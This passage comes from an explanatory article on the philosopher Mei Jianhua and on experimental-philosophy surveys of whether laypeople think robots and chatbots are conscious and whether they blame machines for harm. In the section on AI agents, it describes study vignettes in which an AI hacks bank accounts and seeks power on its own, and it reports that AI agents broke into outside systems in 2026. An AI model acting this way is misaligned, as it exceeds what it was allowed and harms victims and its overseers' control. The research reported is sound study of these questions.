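# Mei Jianhua, experimental philosophy and ordinary judgements about machine minds

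## Who is Mei Jianhua, and what is experimental philosophy?

Mei Jianhua (born 1980) is a professor of philosophy at Shanxi University in northern China. He works on the philosophy of mind, the philosophy of artificial intelligence and experimental philosophy. Experimental philosophers use surveys, experiments and other empirical methods to study philosophical questions. Some study how people without philosophical training judge machines, such as whether they think a robot can feel pain or deserves blame when it hurts someone. No known experiment by Mei deals with machine minds, so he is connected to the subject through his methods and research interests.

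### Career and positions

In 2022–2023 Mei was a fellow at the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank. According to the institute's profile of him, *Jianhua Mei*, he took his doctorate at Peking University in analytic and comparative philosophy. Analytic philosophy works by close argument and the analysis of concepts, while comparative philosophy compares traditions, in Mei's case Chinese and Western. His interests include mind and AI, metaphysics (the study of what exists at the most general level) and pre-Qin philosophy (Chinese thought from before the empire was unified in 221 BCE). He mainly asks how to understand consciousness, causality, the self and reality in the light of present-day science.

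His project as a fellow was on the metaphysics of virtual reality. He planned to use Eastern and Western metaphysics, and the technology itself, to work out what reality is and give virtual reality a metaphysical foundation. Roughly, the question is whether a room that someone can enter only through a headset is real, and in what sense.

Mei also edits a journal, though sources give it different names. Renmin University in Beijing introduced him in 2025 as editor-in-chief of *Cognitive Science (Bilingual Journal)*, whereas the Berggruen profile calls him the sponsor of *Human Cognition*. These may well be the Chinese and English titles of one periodical. A *Journal of Human Cognition* certainly exists, and it published *Understanding the Interaction Between Philosophy and Science in Contemporary Times* (Jiang and Xue, 2024), a conversation by two members of Mei's school. Jiang argues there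 that cognitive science is no longer purely a natural science, because scientists and humanists now work on the same problems from different backgrounds, a description that fits Mei's mix of interests.

### What Mei has said about AI

On 28 March 2025 Mei gave an evening seminar in Beijing, announced in Renmin University of China's *Rethinking the Relationship between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (2025), with the subtitle "From the Turing Test to Deepseek". The Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, replaces the question of whether a machine can think with the more practical question of whether someone exchanging written messages with it can tell it from a human being. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose cheap and capable language models had drawn worldwide attention a couple of months before the seminar. The subtitle shows that Mei's subject ranged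 from a thought experiment to a working product, but not what he argued.

He spoke about AI again at the Fangtang Forum, which an institute at Tsinghua University runs. This was probably the forum of 22 June 2026, whose theme was philosophical answers to key questions about the next step in AI. In *2026方塘论坛在京举行 探讨AI时代的关键哲学问题*, the journalist 巩 (2026) lists panels on AI and the theory of knowledge, computational philosophy and AI ethics, human worth after work, and the future of scholarship, but does not mention Mei.

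Mei gave his own views on AI in an interview after the forum, *对话哲学学者梅剑华* (2026), which the Beijing daily 新京报 published in August. The interviewer asked about children who grow up in digital surroundings and have less and less bodily experience of the world. Mei said that in theory AI can simulate anything people can imagine. In practice, he said, its effect depends on the user. A person with a rich everyday life gains from it, while a person without one may find it limiting. He thought an autistic child might build some initial confidence in a virtual world, but that other children need protection against their lives narrowing to it.

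He also talked about his elder brother, who had late-stage lung cancer and discussed each of his doctors' treatment plans with Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. The brother became something of an expert, and Mei thought his brother came to know himself better through the AI.

All of this concerns what AI does for people or to them. The remark about simulation comes nearest to the question of machine minds, but it does not settle it. A computer that simulates a rainstorm does not get wet. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether simulating a feeling similarly fails to produce a real one, and Mei did not address this in the interview.

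### How an experimental study works

In *Experimental Philosophy*, Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026) define the practice by its use of empirical methods for philosophical purposes. They argue for it on the grounds that philosophers rely on assumptions, many of them about how people think or how the world is, and that plausible assumptions of this sort often turn out to be false. Philosophers can sometimes check an assumption against existing science, but scientists have their own interests and may never have studied the question, in which case someone has to run the study.

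One of the first examples concerned free will. The philosopher Robert Kane wrote in 1999 that "most ordinary people start out as natural incompatibilists". Incompatibilists think nobody acts freely in a deterministic world, where earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Compatibilists think free will is possible in such a world. Kane's claim is about ordinary people, so a survey can test it. In 2006 Eddy Nahmias and colleagues described people in a deterministic universe doing things such as stealing a necklace, and asked laypeople whether those people acted of their own free will. Participants tended to answer yes, which suggests they are compatibilists, though later researchers have disputed that interpretation.

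A short story of this kind is called a vignette, and most vignette studies follow the same steps. The researcher starts with a philosophical claim, which is nearly always too general to test directly, and derives a prediction about how people will answer a particular question. This prediction depends on further assumptions. The free-will study, for instance, assumes that participants understood that the universe in the story is deterministic; if they didn't, their answers aren't evidence about compatibilism. The researcher then writes the story, often only a paragraph long, and a question that participants answer with yes or no or a point on a scale. To find out what influences the answers, the researcher writes two versions of the story that differ in a single respect and gives each participant one of them at random. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, schooling,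 temperament and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the likely cause is the difference between the stories.

An invented example shows how researchers check whether a difference is "more than chance". Suppose 100 people read about a robot with a human face that damages its hand, and another 100 read the same story about a robot shaped like a box. When asked whether the robot felt pain, 40% of the first group and 20% of the second say yes. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary from sample to sample, is √(0.4 × 0.6/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100), or about 6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the observed difference, so the true difference plausibly lies between 8 and 32 points. Because that range excludes zero, the researcher can conclude that the face made a difference.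 With only 25 people in each group, the same percentages would give an interval from about −5 to 45 points, and the researcher could not rule out that the face made no difference.

Sample size matters a good deal, and Sytsma and colleagues concede that the samples and statistical reporting in some early studies fell short of present standards. Samples have since grown, and more researchers now preregister their work, recording their hypotheses and study design in advance so that they cannot quietly change them to fit the results.

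Researchers can randomly assign people to stories but not to cultures, which matters for anyone with Mei's comparative interests. If Chinese and American participants answer differently, the cause may be a difference in how they think, or it may be the translation, their education or how used they are to questionnaires.

Frank Jackson, a prominent defender of conceptual analysis, granted in 1998 that what people find intuitive is an empirical question, but he thought philosophers could usually rely on their own intuitions or put cases to their students. A show of hands in a lecture room can be unreliable because students see one another's hands and may guess which answer the lecturer wants, and the lecturer counts with a result in mind. Experimental philosophers instead hand out separate questionnaires and tally the answers carefully. They may also have a neutral person run the session, or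 else recruit participants from someone else's course.

Questionnaires are the most familiar tool of experimental philosophy, but far from the only one. In *哲学的实验范式与实验方法*, a Chinese overview of the movement, 何 and 周 distinguish surveys from what they call real experiments. Surveys grew out of the philosopher's thought experiment and are easy to run, but they are limited in what they can study. Real experiments are closer to laboratory science and require more equipment and skill. 何 and 周 also remarked that Chinese scholars had reviewed and translated work in experimental philosophy but lagged in doing experiments. They still called the school new when they wrote, so the remark is weak evidence about China today.

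Eric Schwitzgebel's 2009 study of ethicists used library records rather than vignettes. Aristotle wrote that people study virtue in order to become good. Schwitzgebel reasoned that if such study works, books of interest mainly to ethicists should go missing from libraries less often than comparable philosophy books. He checked the status of fairly obscure volumes at 32 academic libraries and found that the ethics books were more likely to be missing. Missing books may be a poor measure of virtue, and Schwitzgebel and his collaborators went on to use others, such as whether ethicists clear up their rubbish after talks and answer students' emails promptly. The results were mostly similar, with some exceptions. In later work, for example, students who studied the ethics of eating meat ate less of it. Mei made a related point about judging people when he told 新京报 that expressing an idea and living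 by it are often two different things. This applies to surveys too, since a person who answers "no" to "can a robot suffer?" may still flinch when someone kicks one.

### Intuitions as evidence and intuitions on trial

An intuition, as philosophers use the word, is a judgement about a case that seems right to a person who has not inferred it from a theory. Philosophers use intuitions to test theories, an approach called the method of cases. According to one theory, knowledge is justified true belief. In a case used to test it, a woman glances at a clock that reads three. It is three, and the clock has always been reliable, but it stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and justified, yet most philosophers judge that she does not know the time. If they are right, the theory is wrong. Philosophers call such stories Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier. In arguments like this, they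 treat the intuition as data that a theory has to fit or explain away.

An experimental philosopher can take part in that work without changing its rules. If an argument depends on what people ordinarily count as knowledge, a survey of a few hundred people is better evidence than one professor's sense of how the word is used. The survey result becomes a premise, and the rest of the argument stays the same.

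Experimental philosophers also test whether intuitions deserve trust. They vary something that should make no difference to the right answer and check whether people's answers change. Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe did this for moral responsibility in 2007. Participants tended to treat responsibility as compatible with determinism when a particular person's behaviour was described concretely, but as incompatible when the question was abstract. Whether determinism rules out responsibility does not depend on how vivid the example is, so at least one set of answers looks mistaken. The experiment alone cannot show which. Perhaps a vivid crime makes people angry and the anger distorts their judgement, or perhaps people only understand what responsibility is when they consider a concrete act.

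Disagreement between groups is even harder to interpret. If respondents in two countries disagree about the woman and the clock, one group may be wrong, or their words for "know" may have slightly different meanings, in which case both can be right.

Mei emphasizes this critical side when he explains experimental philosophy. He told 新京报 that traditional Western philosophy is fundamentally a philosophy of elites, with very few women or people of other skin colours among its authors, and that much philosophy depends on intuitions that may differ with gender, culture or occupation. He places the method close to cultural and social psychology. In his example from ethics, someone has the intuition that killing is wrong, extends it to killing anyone, and so arrives at an ethical theory. The experimental philosopher wants to know what in human cognition the original intuition is based on. Mei contrasts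 this with science, where questions are settled by experiment, whatever the inquirer thinks.

He also mentioned, as a classic case, that an emotional region is the active part of the brain when people make rational judgements. That claim is too sweeping. He was probably thinking of brain-imaging studies of moral dilemmas, in which only some kinds of dilemma produced the effect. In the same conversation he said he is not an "experimentalist", but he was rejecting every philosophical label ending in "-ist", so the remark is poor evidence about what research he does.

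Mei's most ambitious suggestion is that the contrast between Chinese and Greek philosophy is related to how people think. On his account, Chinese philosophers cared more about self-cultivation and developed new ideas by writing commentaries on old texts, while the Greeks pursued truth through reasoning and refutation, and their successors felt free to overturn their views. A vignette study could show that people in China and Greece answer differently today, but not why authors wrote as they did more than two thousand years ago. The custom of writing commentaries might explain much of the contrast even if everyone's intuitions were the same.

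### Phenomenal consciousness

Whether a machine has a mind depends largely on which part of a mind is meant. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. In *人工意识*, an introduction for general readers, the computer scientist 林 (2025) gives the sourness of a lemon as an example and holds that no physical description can fully convey it. A chemical sensor can measure the acid in lemon juice more exactly than any tongue, but asking whether the sensor is phenomenally conscious means asking whether anything tastes sour to it.

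林 also uses "consciousness" for awareness, such as noticing that one is thinking or that there is something red ahead. Everyday speech does not distinguish the two senses, which makes survey questions awkward to write. Someone who agrees that a robot "sees red" may mean that red looks some way to the robot, or only that it can use its camera to sort red boxes from green ones.

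## Do ordinary people think machines have minds?

Studies since 2007 have found that most people credit machines with some mental abilities but not others. People often say that a robot or chatbot knows things, plans or makes choices, but far fewer say that it feels pain or pleasure. Writers on AI often overstate survey findings by claiming that most of the public believes ChatGPT is conscious.

### Agency and experience

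Much of this research goes back to a 2007 study by the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. According to *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, a review by the philosopher Kevin Reuter, more than 1,200 people compared thirteen characters two at a time, including a baby, a frog, a dead person, God and a robot. A typical question was "Which is more capable of feeling hunger: a frog or a fetus?" The researchers looked for capacities whose scores rose and fell together. If people thought a character could feel hunger and fear, they generally thought it could feel pain and pleasure too. Thought, memory and planning formed a second group. Gray and her colleagues called the two groups experience and agency, and together these accounted for 97% of the variation in the data.

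People rated God high in agency and low in experience. They rated the robot below an adult human on both dimensions. *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, a study of how people react to a moving gelatine snack, notes that the gap was especially wide for experience, where the robot scored near zero.

The number of dimensions depends partly on how researchers ask. Each of Gray's participants judged a single capacity across many characters. In 2017 Weisman and colleagues instead had each participant rate one entity, such as a beetle or a robot, on many capacities. They found three groups of capacities, which they called body (hunger, pain, fear), heart (pride, embarrassment) and mind (seeing, remembering, choosing). Both schemes put pain and planning in different groups.

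*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) summarises a later study of eight real products, in which participants rated the Roomba vacuum cleaner lowest for experience and the human-like robots Sophia and Atlas highest. They still rated all eight below a human fetus for experience and below a frog for agency.

Sophia and Atlas differ from a vacuum cleaner in their behaviour as well as their human appearance. Bryce Huebner tried to isolate the effect of the body in an experiment that Joshua Knobe describes in his Scientific American article *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?* Participants read about a robot that acted exactly like a human being. They accepted that it believes triangles have three sides, but not that it feels happy when it gets what it wants. Huebner also varied whether a brain or a computer processor controlled the creature. In both cases, people were more willing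 to attribute feelings to a creature with a human-looking body.

Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery suspected that people do not treat all experiences alike. In *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, Wyrwa (2022) describes their 2010 experiment. Participants read about Jimmy, a small robot that does not look human. In one version, Jimmy has to pick out a red box from among blue and green ones and put it in front of a door, and does so. In the other, the red box gives Jimmy an electric shock, and Jimmy doesn't try to move it again. Participants then answered "Did Jimmy see red?" or "Did Jimmy feel pain?" on a scale from 1 (clearly no) to 7 (clearly yes).

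Laypeople averaged 5.15 for red and 2.54 for pain, while people with a philosophical background averaged 3.48 for red. Philosophers usually regard seeing red and feeling pain as examples of phenomenal consciousness, so they would expect a robot to do both or neither. Laypeople's answers did not follow that pattern, and Sytsma and Machery concluded that laypeople do not share the philosophers' concept. A later project that repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy also found laypeople more willing than philosophers to say the robot saw red.

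### Machines that answer back

The participants in those experiments had never met Jimmy, but most people have now at least heard of chatbots. In *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, and 29% named chatbots while 8% named robots or science fiction.

Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, surveyed 300 people in the United States. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 (it clearly has none) to 100 (it clearly has it). About a third chose 1, and the rest gave it some degree of consciousness. People who used ChatGPT more were more likely to rate it above 1. Conversation may lead people to see a mind in the system, or people who already see one may talk to it more.

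Any answer above 1 counts as "some degree", so the distribution of answers matters. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, repeated the question with 410 US adults in the summer of 2024, and 57% answered above 1. The mean was 21.5 but the median was 6, so about half the participants gave ChatGPT 6 points out of 100 or fewer. Someone who answers 6 may only be unwilling to rule the possibility out. The fall from 67% to 57% is hard to explain by chance, but the second study included an extra task, so the fall is weak evidence that opinion had changed.

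The same participants rated ChatGPT on twenty specific mental states. The ten related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, averaged 59 out of 100, and the ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness, averaged 12. Participants also answered quiz questions about national populations and could change their answers after seeing advice they believed came from ChatGPT. Those who rated it more intelligent took more of the advice, but those who rated it more conscious took no more, and if anything slightly less.

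A median of 6 out of 100 does not support the following claims that most people think AI is conscious. In a University of Waterloo announcement of the 2024 study, Colombatto said that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality". *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) cites that study and one other as finding that most participants claimed ChatGPT was conscious. 林 tells Chinese readers that the public generally thinks chatbots are conscious and experts generally think they are not.

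For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They told respondents that subjective experience means experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling. The median estimate of the chance that some AI system already had it was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. The public's median rose to 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100, and the researchers' rose to 25% and 70%.

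Most of the public also thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books, but most researchers did not. Anyone who holds the public's view has a reason to think it more likely that AI systems have subjective experience as they take on such work.

Other surveys have produced results that seem incompatible. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* surveyed 1,736 people in Poland using a 1–100 scale and found that 74% gave ChatGPT at least minimal consciousness. *AI and Consciousness* (2026), a review, cites a representative US survey in which about 20% judged that sentient AI already exists. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), about half of all respondents, both members of the public and people who work in the field, strongly rejected the claims that AI models are or will become capable of thought and of consciousness.

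Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the questions ask. A person who thinks there is a 5% chance that ChatGPT feels something might answer 5 on the hundred-point scale and be counted in the majority who "attribute consciousness". The same person would say no if asked whether sentient AI exists.

For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes, then rate it straight afterwards on five-point scales. Most participants rated the chatbot as conscious when asked directly, but very few brought up consciousness themselves. On the consciousness scale, 75% chose one of the two highest points. When asked an open question about what had made the chatbot seem human or not, about a third mentioned the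 flow of the conversation, 22.5% mentioned the speed of its replies, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave some of their 2,400 participants a chatbot with a human name, a chattier style, varying response times and a warm manner, and gave others a plain, factual one. Users found the first chatbot more humanlike, but not significantly more conscious. In Huebner's study, by contrast, a human-looking body made people more willing to attribute feelings. The two results are compatible if a body matters more than a manner of speaking, or if people who call a chatbot "conscious" do not mean that it has feelings.

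Studies conflict on which parts of a chatbot's behaviour lead people to think it is conscious. *AI models as consciousness attributors* summarises an earlier survey, *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), in which self-reflection and expressions of emotion mattered more than apparent knowledge. Respondents to that survey sometimes disagreed about whether a cue counted for or against consciousness. Zarinah Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, concluded from a global survey that people judge by whether an AI learns and adapts, not by what it says about emotions.

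### Do people mean it literally?

A driver who says "the satnav thinks we're on the motorway" may not believe that the satnav thinks anything. In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) distinguish three attitudes to such talk. A realist believes the robot has the mental state, an anti-realist believes it does not, and an agnostic has no settled view. They asked 66 Swedish speakers which position matched their own view of whether robots have "thoughts and intentions".

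Of the 66 participants, 47 (71%) chose anti-realism about today's robots, 16 chose agnosticism and 3 chose realism. When the question was about robots in principle, including future ones, 34 chose anti-realism and 12 chose realism. Participants then considered fifteen statements about thinking, such as "Thinking requires a nervous system", and chose again. Sixty kept the same position.

This was a small pilot study of people who were easy to recruit, and Thellman and colleagues did not check whether participants ordinarily talk about robots as having beliefs. Still, nearly everyone declined to say that today's robots really have thoughts and intentions, even though these belong to agency, the side of the mind that people grant to machines most freely. Some of the people who agreed that Huebner's robot "believes" something, or who rated ChatGPT highly for planning, may have been speaking as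 the driver does.

### Evidence from China

Mei has suggested that intuitions may differ with culture. Teng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multicultural experiences enhance human altruism toward robots*, compared 217 Chinese and 313 Western participants. In both samples, people with more experience of other cultures tended to see more of a mind in robots and to be more altruistic towards them. Mind perception accounted statistically for 43% of the link between multicultural experience and altruism in the Chinese sample and 28% in the Western one, but the overall pattern did not differ significantly between the two.

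These correlations have other possible explanations. People who seek out other cultures may be more open to anything unfamiliar, including robots. Teng and colleagues therefore ran an online priming experiment, in which researchers bring something to participants' minds and then look for an effect on their responses. The results were in the predicted direction but did not confirm a causal effect.

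The average mind-perception score was 3.86 among the Chinese participants and 5.21 among the Western ones. If East Asian traditions made people readier to see a spirit in objects, as some writers have proposed for Japan, one would expect the opposite. But the Western participants were about eight years older on average, and the two groups may have used the scale differently. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found something similar when they asked how humanlike their chatbot was. Japan and South Korea were grouped with the United States and Germany, which together averaged 3.29 out of 5, while Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil averaged 3.98. Agnew reports that people in Arabic-speaking regions flatly reject AI consciousness, so here too people may find a chatbot humanlike without thinking it is conscious.

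China was not one of those ten countries. More recent research on Chinese chatbot users has examined other attitudes. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, for example, reports a link between national identity and trust in systems such as DeepSeek and ChatGPT, but people can trust a system without thinking it has a mind. No known survey has put Colombatto and Fleming's question to a large Chinese sample.

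### Is there an ordinary concept of consciousness?

A survey about whether ChatGPT is "conscious" works only if participants understand the word roughly as the researchers do. Reuter doubts that they do. People talk about pains, fears and colours, and seldom need a word that covers all of them. "Consciousness" appears 21,011 times in a large corpus of American English, but about 13,000 of those uses come from academic articles and science blogs, and many of the rest refer to being awake. In a database of conversations between children and their carers, children used "hurt" 4,348 times and "itch" 43 times. Only one child, a nine-year-old reading a story about a sick rabbit, used "conscious" or anything like it.

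Sytsma and Machery avoided this problem by asking about red and pain, but participants may have meant "see" only in the sense that a camera sees. Sytsma and Ozdemir tested this in 2019 by asking whether Jimmy "experienced" red, and the average answer barely changed. This result helps less than it seems to, because Reuter points to evidence that people also use "experience" differently from philosophers in everyday conversation.

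Fiala, Arico and Nichols let participants choose between verbs, and many preferred to say that the robot "detected" or "identified" the colour. Wyrwa notes that their answer options were uneven and always came in the same order. Sytsma (2013) replied with four new studies in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, and participants in his corrected versions were still willing to say that the robot saw the colour.

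If people do think that Jimmy sees red, we still need to explain why they don't think he feels pain. Sytsma and Machery first proposed that people care whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant, but Sytsma dropped the idea after further experiments. He now thinks people place colours in objects and pains in bodies. On this view, a camera can detect the red in a box, but a machine without flesh has nowhere for a pain to be. Reuter and Sytsma found some independent support for this when they told people about a wounded soldier who feels nothing until the battle is over. 70% said that he had a pain during the battle but did not feel it, though most philosophers consider an unfelt pain a contradiction.

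Wyrwa argues that none of this shows that laypeople lack the concept of phenomenal consciousness. Seeing red and feeling pain are only two states, and people might separate them for many reasons. A fair test would cover every kind of mental state that philosophers count as phenomenal, including sounds, smells, emotions and mental images, as well as states that they count as non-phenomenal. Researchers could then see whether laypeople sort them the same way. He regards the question as open until someone does this properly.

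Sytsma and Snater, in *Supplemental Materials for “Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will”*, cover more ground, with 25 questions and 886 participants from over 100 countries. Some imagined an android that looked exactly like them and ran a perfect computer simulation of their brain. Others imagined a copy of themselves made molecule by molecule. These are four of the average ratings, where 1 is strong disagreement and 7 strong agreement:

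| The duplicate would… | Android | Physical copy |
|---|---|---|
| see colours | 5.61 | 5.66 |
| be conscious | 4.70 | 4.79 |
| feel pain when injured | 4.25 | 4.88 |
| have dreams when asleep | 3.98 | 4.41 |

People rated colours above pain even for the copy made of flesh, so the gap between red and pain is not only about machines. The story said that scientists could not copy a soul, which may have lowered some ratings. Of these four items, only pain differed significantly between the android and the flesh copy. Participants thought the android less likely to feel pain, but about equally likely to be conscious. A high score for "conscious" in a chatbot survey therefore does not necessarily mean that people believe the chatbot can suffer.

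The low rating for dreams also matters. Reuter points out that in several studies people grouped dreaming and vivid imagining with states such as pain, but seeing with thinking. He suggests that people may regard colour as an experience, but only when they attend to what is going on inside someone, as with a colourful dream, rather than to a coloured object. If so, laypeople have something like the philosophers' concept, but a story about a robot sorting boxes fails to bring it out.

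Translation makes ordinary judgements about machine minds harder to interpret. The usual Chinese word for consciousness is 意识. Near the start of his essay, 林 uses a verb formed from it, 意识到 ("to realise"), to describe people noticing that a chatbot is intelligent. A Chinese respondent who agrees that a chatbot has 意识 might therefore mean only that it registers what someone tells it, though the English word "conscious" is ambiguous in much the same way. Even talk of pain may be hard to translate. Liu and Klein argue that philosophers cannot translate one well-known argument about the location of pain into Mandarin, but Nie disagrees.

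Among Sytsma and Snater's participants, native and non-native speakers of English gave similar ratings for whether the android would see colours (5.58 and 5.64) and feel pain (4.40 and 4.14), but they all read the questions in English. Researchers could separate the effect of the word from that of the culture by randomly assigning people fluent in both Chinese and English to answer in one language or the other. No known study has done this for machine consciousness.

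## Do people blame machines for harm?

Many people blame machines for harm, though usually less than they would blame a human who did the same thing, and they tend to blame a human as well. The findings are hard to compare because "blame" and "responsibility" can refer to several judgements.

### Cause, wrongness, blame and punishment

Suppose an automated car brakes too late and breaks a pedestrian's leg. Almost everyone will agree that the car caused the injury, since the pedestrian would have been unhurt if the car had braked in time. Saying this does not criticize the car, because an icy road can also cause an injury.

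Taking a blind corner too fast is bad driving even when nobody is crossing. Someone who says that the car acted wrongly is judging what it did, whereas blame is a judgement about the agent and normally depends on what the agent knew and could control. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, give the example of a careful driver who has her car checked regularly but loses a wheel on the road. She causes the damage but is not to blame for it. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026) adds that people may consider an actor's authority, duties and opportunities to prevent the error.

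Punishment goes further, because it means making the culprit suffer in some way. A court can fine a driver or take away her licence, but a car has no money and presumably does not mind being kept off the road. Someone could therefore think that the car caused the injury and drove badly, but that only its engineers deserve blame or punishment.

Kneer and Christen asked about the first three judgements separately. Their 307 participants, from the United States, Japan and Germany, read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. In one version the pilot was a man called Woods, and in the other it was an AI system called EMEX2. Participants rated how wrong the bombing was, and how far the pilot and the general were causally and morally responsible, on scales from 1 to 7.

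Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions, but they held the AI much less morally responsible than the human pilot, by an average of 0.89 standard deviations. The gap ranged from 0.62 in the United States to 1.22 in Germany. The AI's average rating for moral responsibility was still above the midpoint of the scale, although in Japan the difference from the midpoint was not statistically significant.

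### Guilty states of mind

Lawyers call the guilty state of mind behind an offence *mens rea*. It can be an intention to do harm, or just knowledge of a risk. If people attribute such states to machines, that might explain why they blame machines for harm.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested this idea with 513 people in the United States. Each participant read one of twelve versions of a story in which Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields, uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is a human employee, a company or a robot, and either knows about the pollution or does not. In some versions a dry season leaves many people ill, and in the others heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers.

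Participants judged the action much more wrong, and Jarvis much more blameworthy, when Jarvis knew of the risk. This was as true of the robot as of the human being. The kind of agent mattered less, making no overall difference to judgements of wrongness and only a small difference to judgements of blame.

Oddly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there are victims, people want to find a human who can answer for the harm. The evidence for this effect is weak. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large less than 5% of the time. The p-value was 0.047 when the robot knew of the risk and 0.078 when it did not.

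Participants also agreed that the robot knew it would pollute the water, but they had read this in the story. To test whether they meant it literally, Stuart and Kneer had them rate four statements side by side: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. Participants who were speaking figuratively should have preferred the more cautious wordings for the robot. They did not, and Stuart and Kneer concluded that people really attribute knowledge to robots.

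However, participants also rated the four wordings almost alike for the human employee, though nobody doubts that people literally know things. Many participants may therefore have ignored the quotation marks. Thellman and colleagues put the question more directly in a Swedish pilot study, and most participants rejected the literal reading.

### From cars to AI agents

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, gave participants stories similar to the pedestrian case. In these stories, a car under the shared control of a primary and a secondary driver killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

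Other researchers have found the reverse. *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025) notes that people often blame self-driving cars more than they blame human drivers for similar accidents. This is a different comparison, though, because a car driving alone has no careless human sharing control who could take the blame.

More recent experiments concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants about an AI that hacks bank accounts to make money for its user. This is no longer far-fetched, since agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026. About 160 people read one of three versions. In one, the user ordered the hacking. In another, the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack. In the last, the AI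 decided by itself to seek power and stole the money for that purpose. These are the average ratings from 0 to 100:

| Who decided what | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and method | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chose goal, AI chose method | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chose goal and method | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

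When an AI followed orders, participants saw it more as a cause of the harm than as blameworthy. When it chose the method itself, blame for the AI rose by 26 points and blame for the user fell by 37. Carro and Lagnado attribute the shift to autonomy, but the user in that version also did not ask for a crime, which would lower the user's blame in any case. Letting the AI choose its own goal as well made almost no further difference.

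In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Participants then saw the human as the greater cause, even where the AI had done the same thing in the original story. An AI may therefore get most of the blame when its partner is innocent, but still less than a person would get in its place.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that people had a weaker moral response to discrimination by an AI than by a human being. In *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making*, they measured people's thoughts, feelings and intended actions after an unfair decision, and combined them into a single score. For gender discrimination, the average was 4.49 when an AI had made the decision and 5.28 when a human being had, with similar gaps for age and education. Hu and colleagues attribute the weaker response to the lower agency and experience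 that people see in AI. They were able to strengthen the response by making the AI seem more human and adjusting people's expectations.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers worry that some harms will leave nobody to blame. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under the leading moral theories and how much we firmly intuit that somebody must bear.

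Andreas Matthias described the problem for learning machines in 2004. People are normally responsible only for what they can sufficiently control, and a machine that learns may come to behave in ways its makers and users can neither predict nor control. Suppose the automated car's engineers tested it thoroughly, its owner was sitting in the back seat, and the car had learned to behave at dusk in a way nobody could have foreseen. It then seems unfair to blame the engineers or the owner for the pedestrian's broken leg.

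The car is no better a candidate for blame. Robert Sparrow, whose 2007 thought experiment Kneer and Christen adapted for their bombing story, argued that an agent can be morally responsible only if others can punish it, and that machines cannot be punished because they cannot suffer. He compared blaming the programmer or commander to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. If he is right about both the machine and the people, nobody is responsible for the harm.

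Critics mostly dispute the claim that the people involved are not responsible. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025) makes an argument from negligence that developers are responsible if they fail to prevent a harm they could have foreseen, because they control how they design and train the system. This argument covers careless developers, but not the harms in the supposed gap, which even careful developers could not foresee. Developers might also deserve blame for falling short of accepted standards, whether or not they could foresee the particular harm, but this would not apply to those who met every standard. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, rejects the idea of a gap and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility.

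John Danaher added a psychological problem in 2016, which he called a retribution gap. If people want to punish someone whenever an agent causes harm, but no one deserves punishment, their desire will go unsatisfied. His argument assumes that people are natural retributivists, who want wrongdoers to suffer because they deserve it, but Kneer and Christen point out that the psychological evidence for this is mixed.

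### Do the makers escape?

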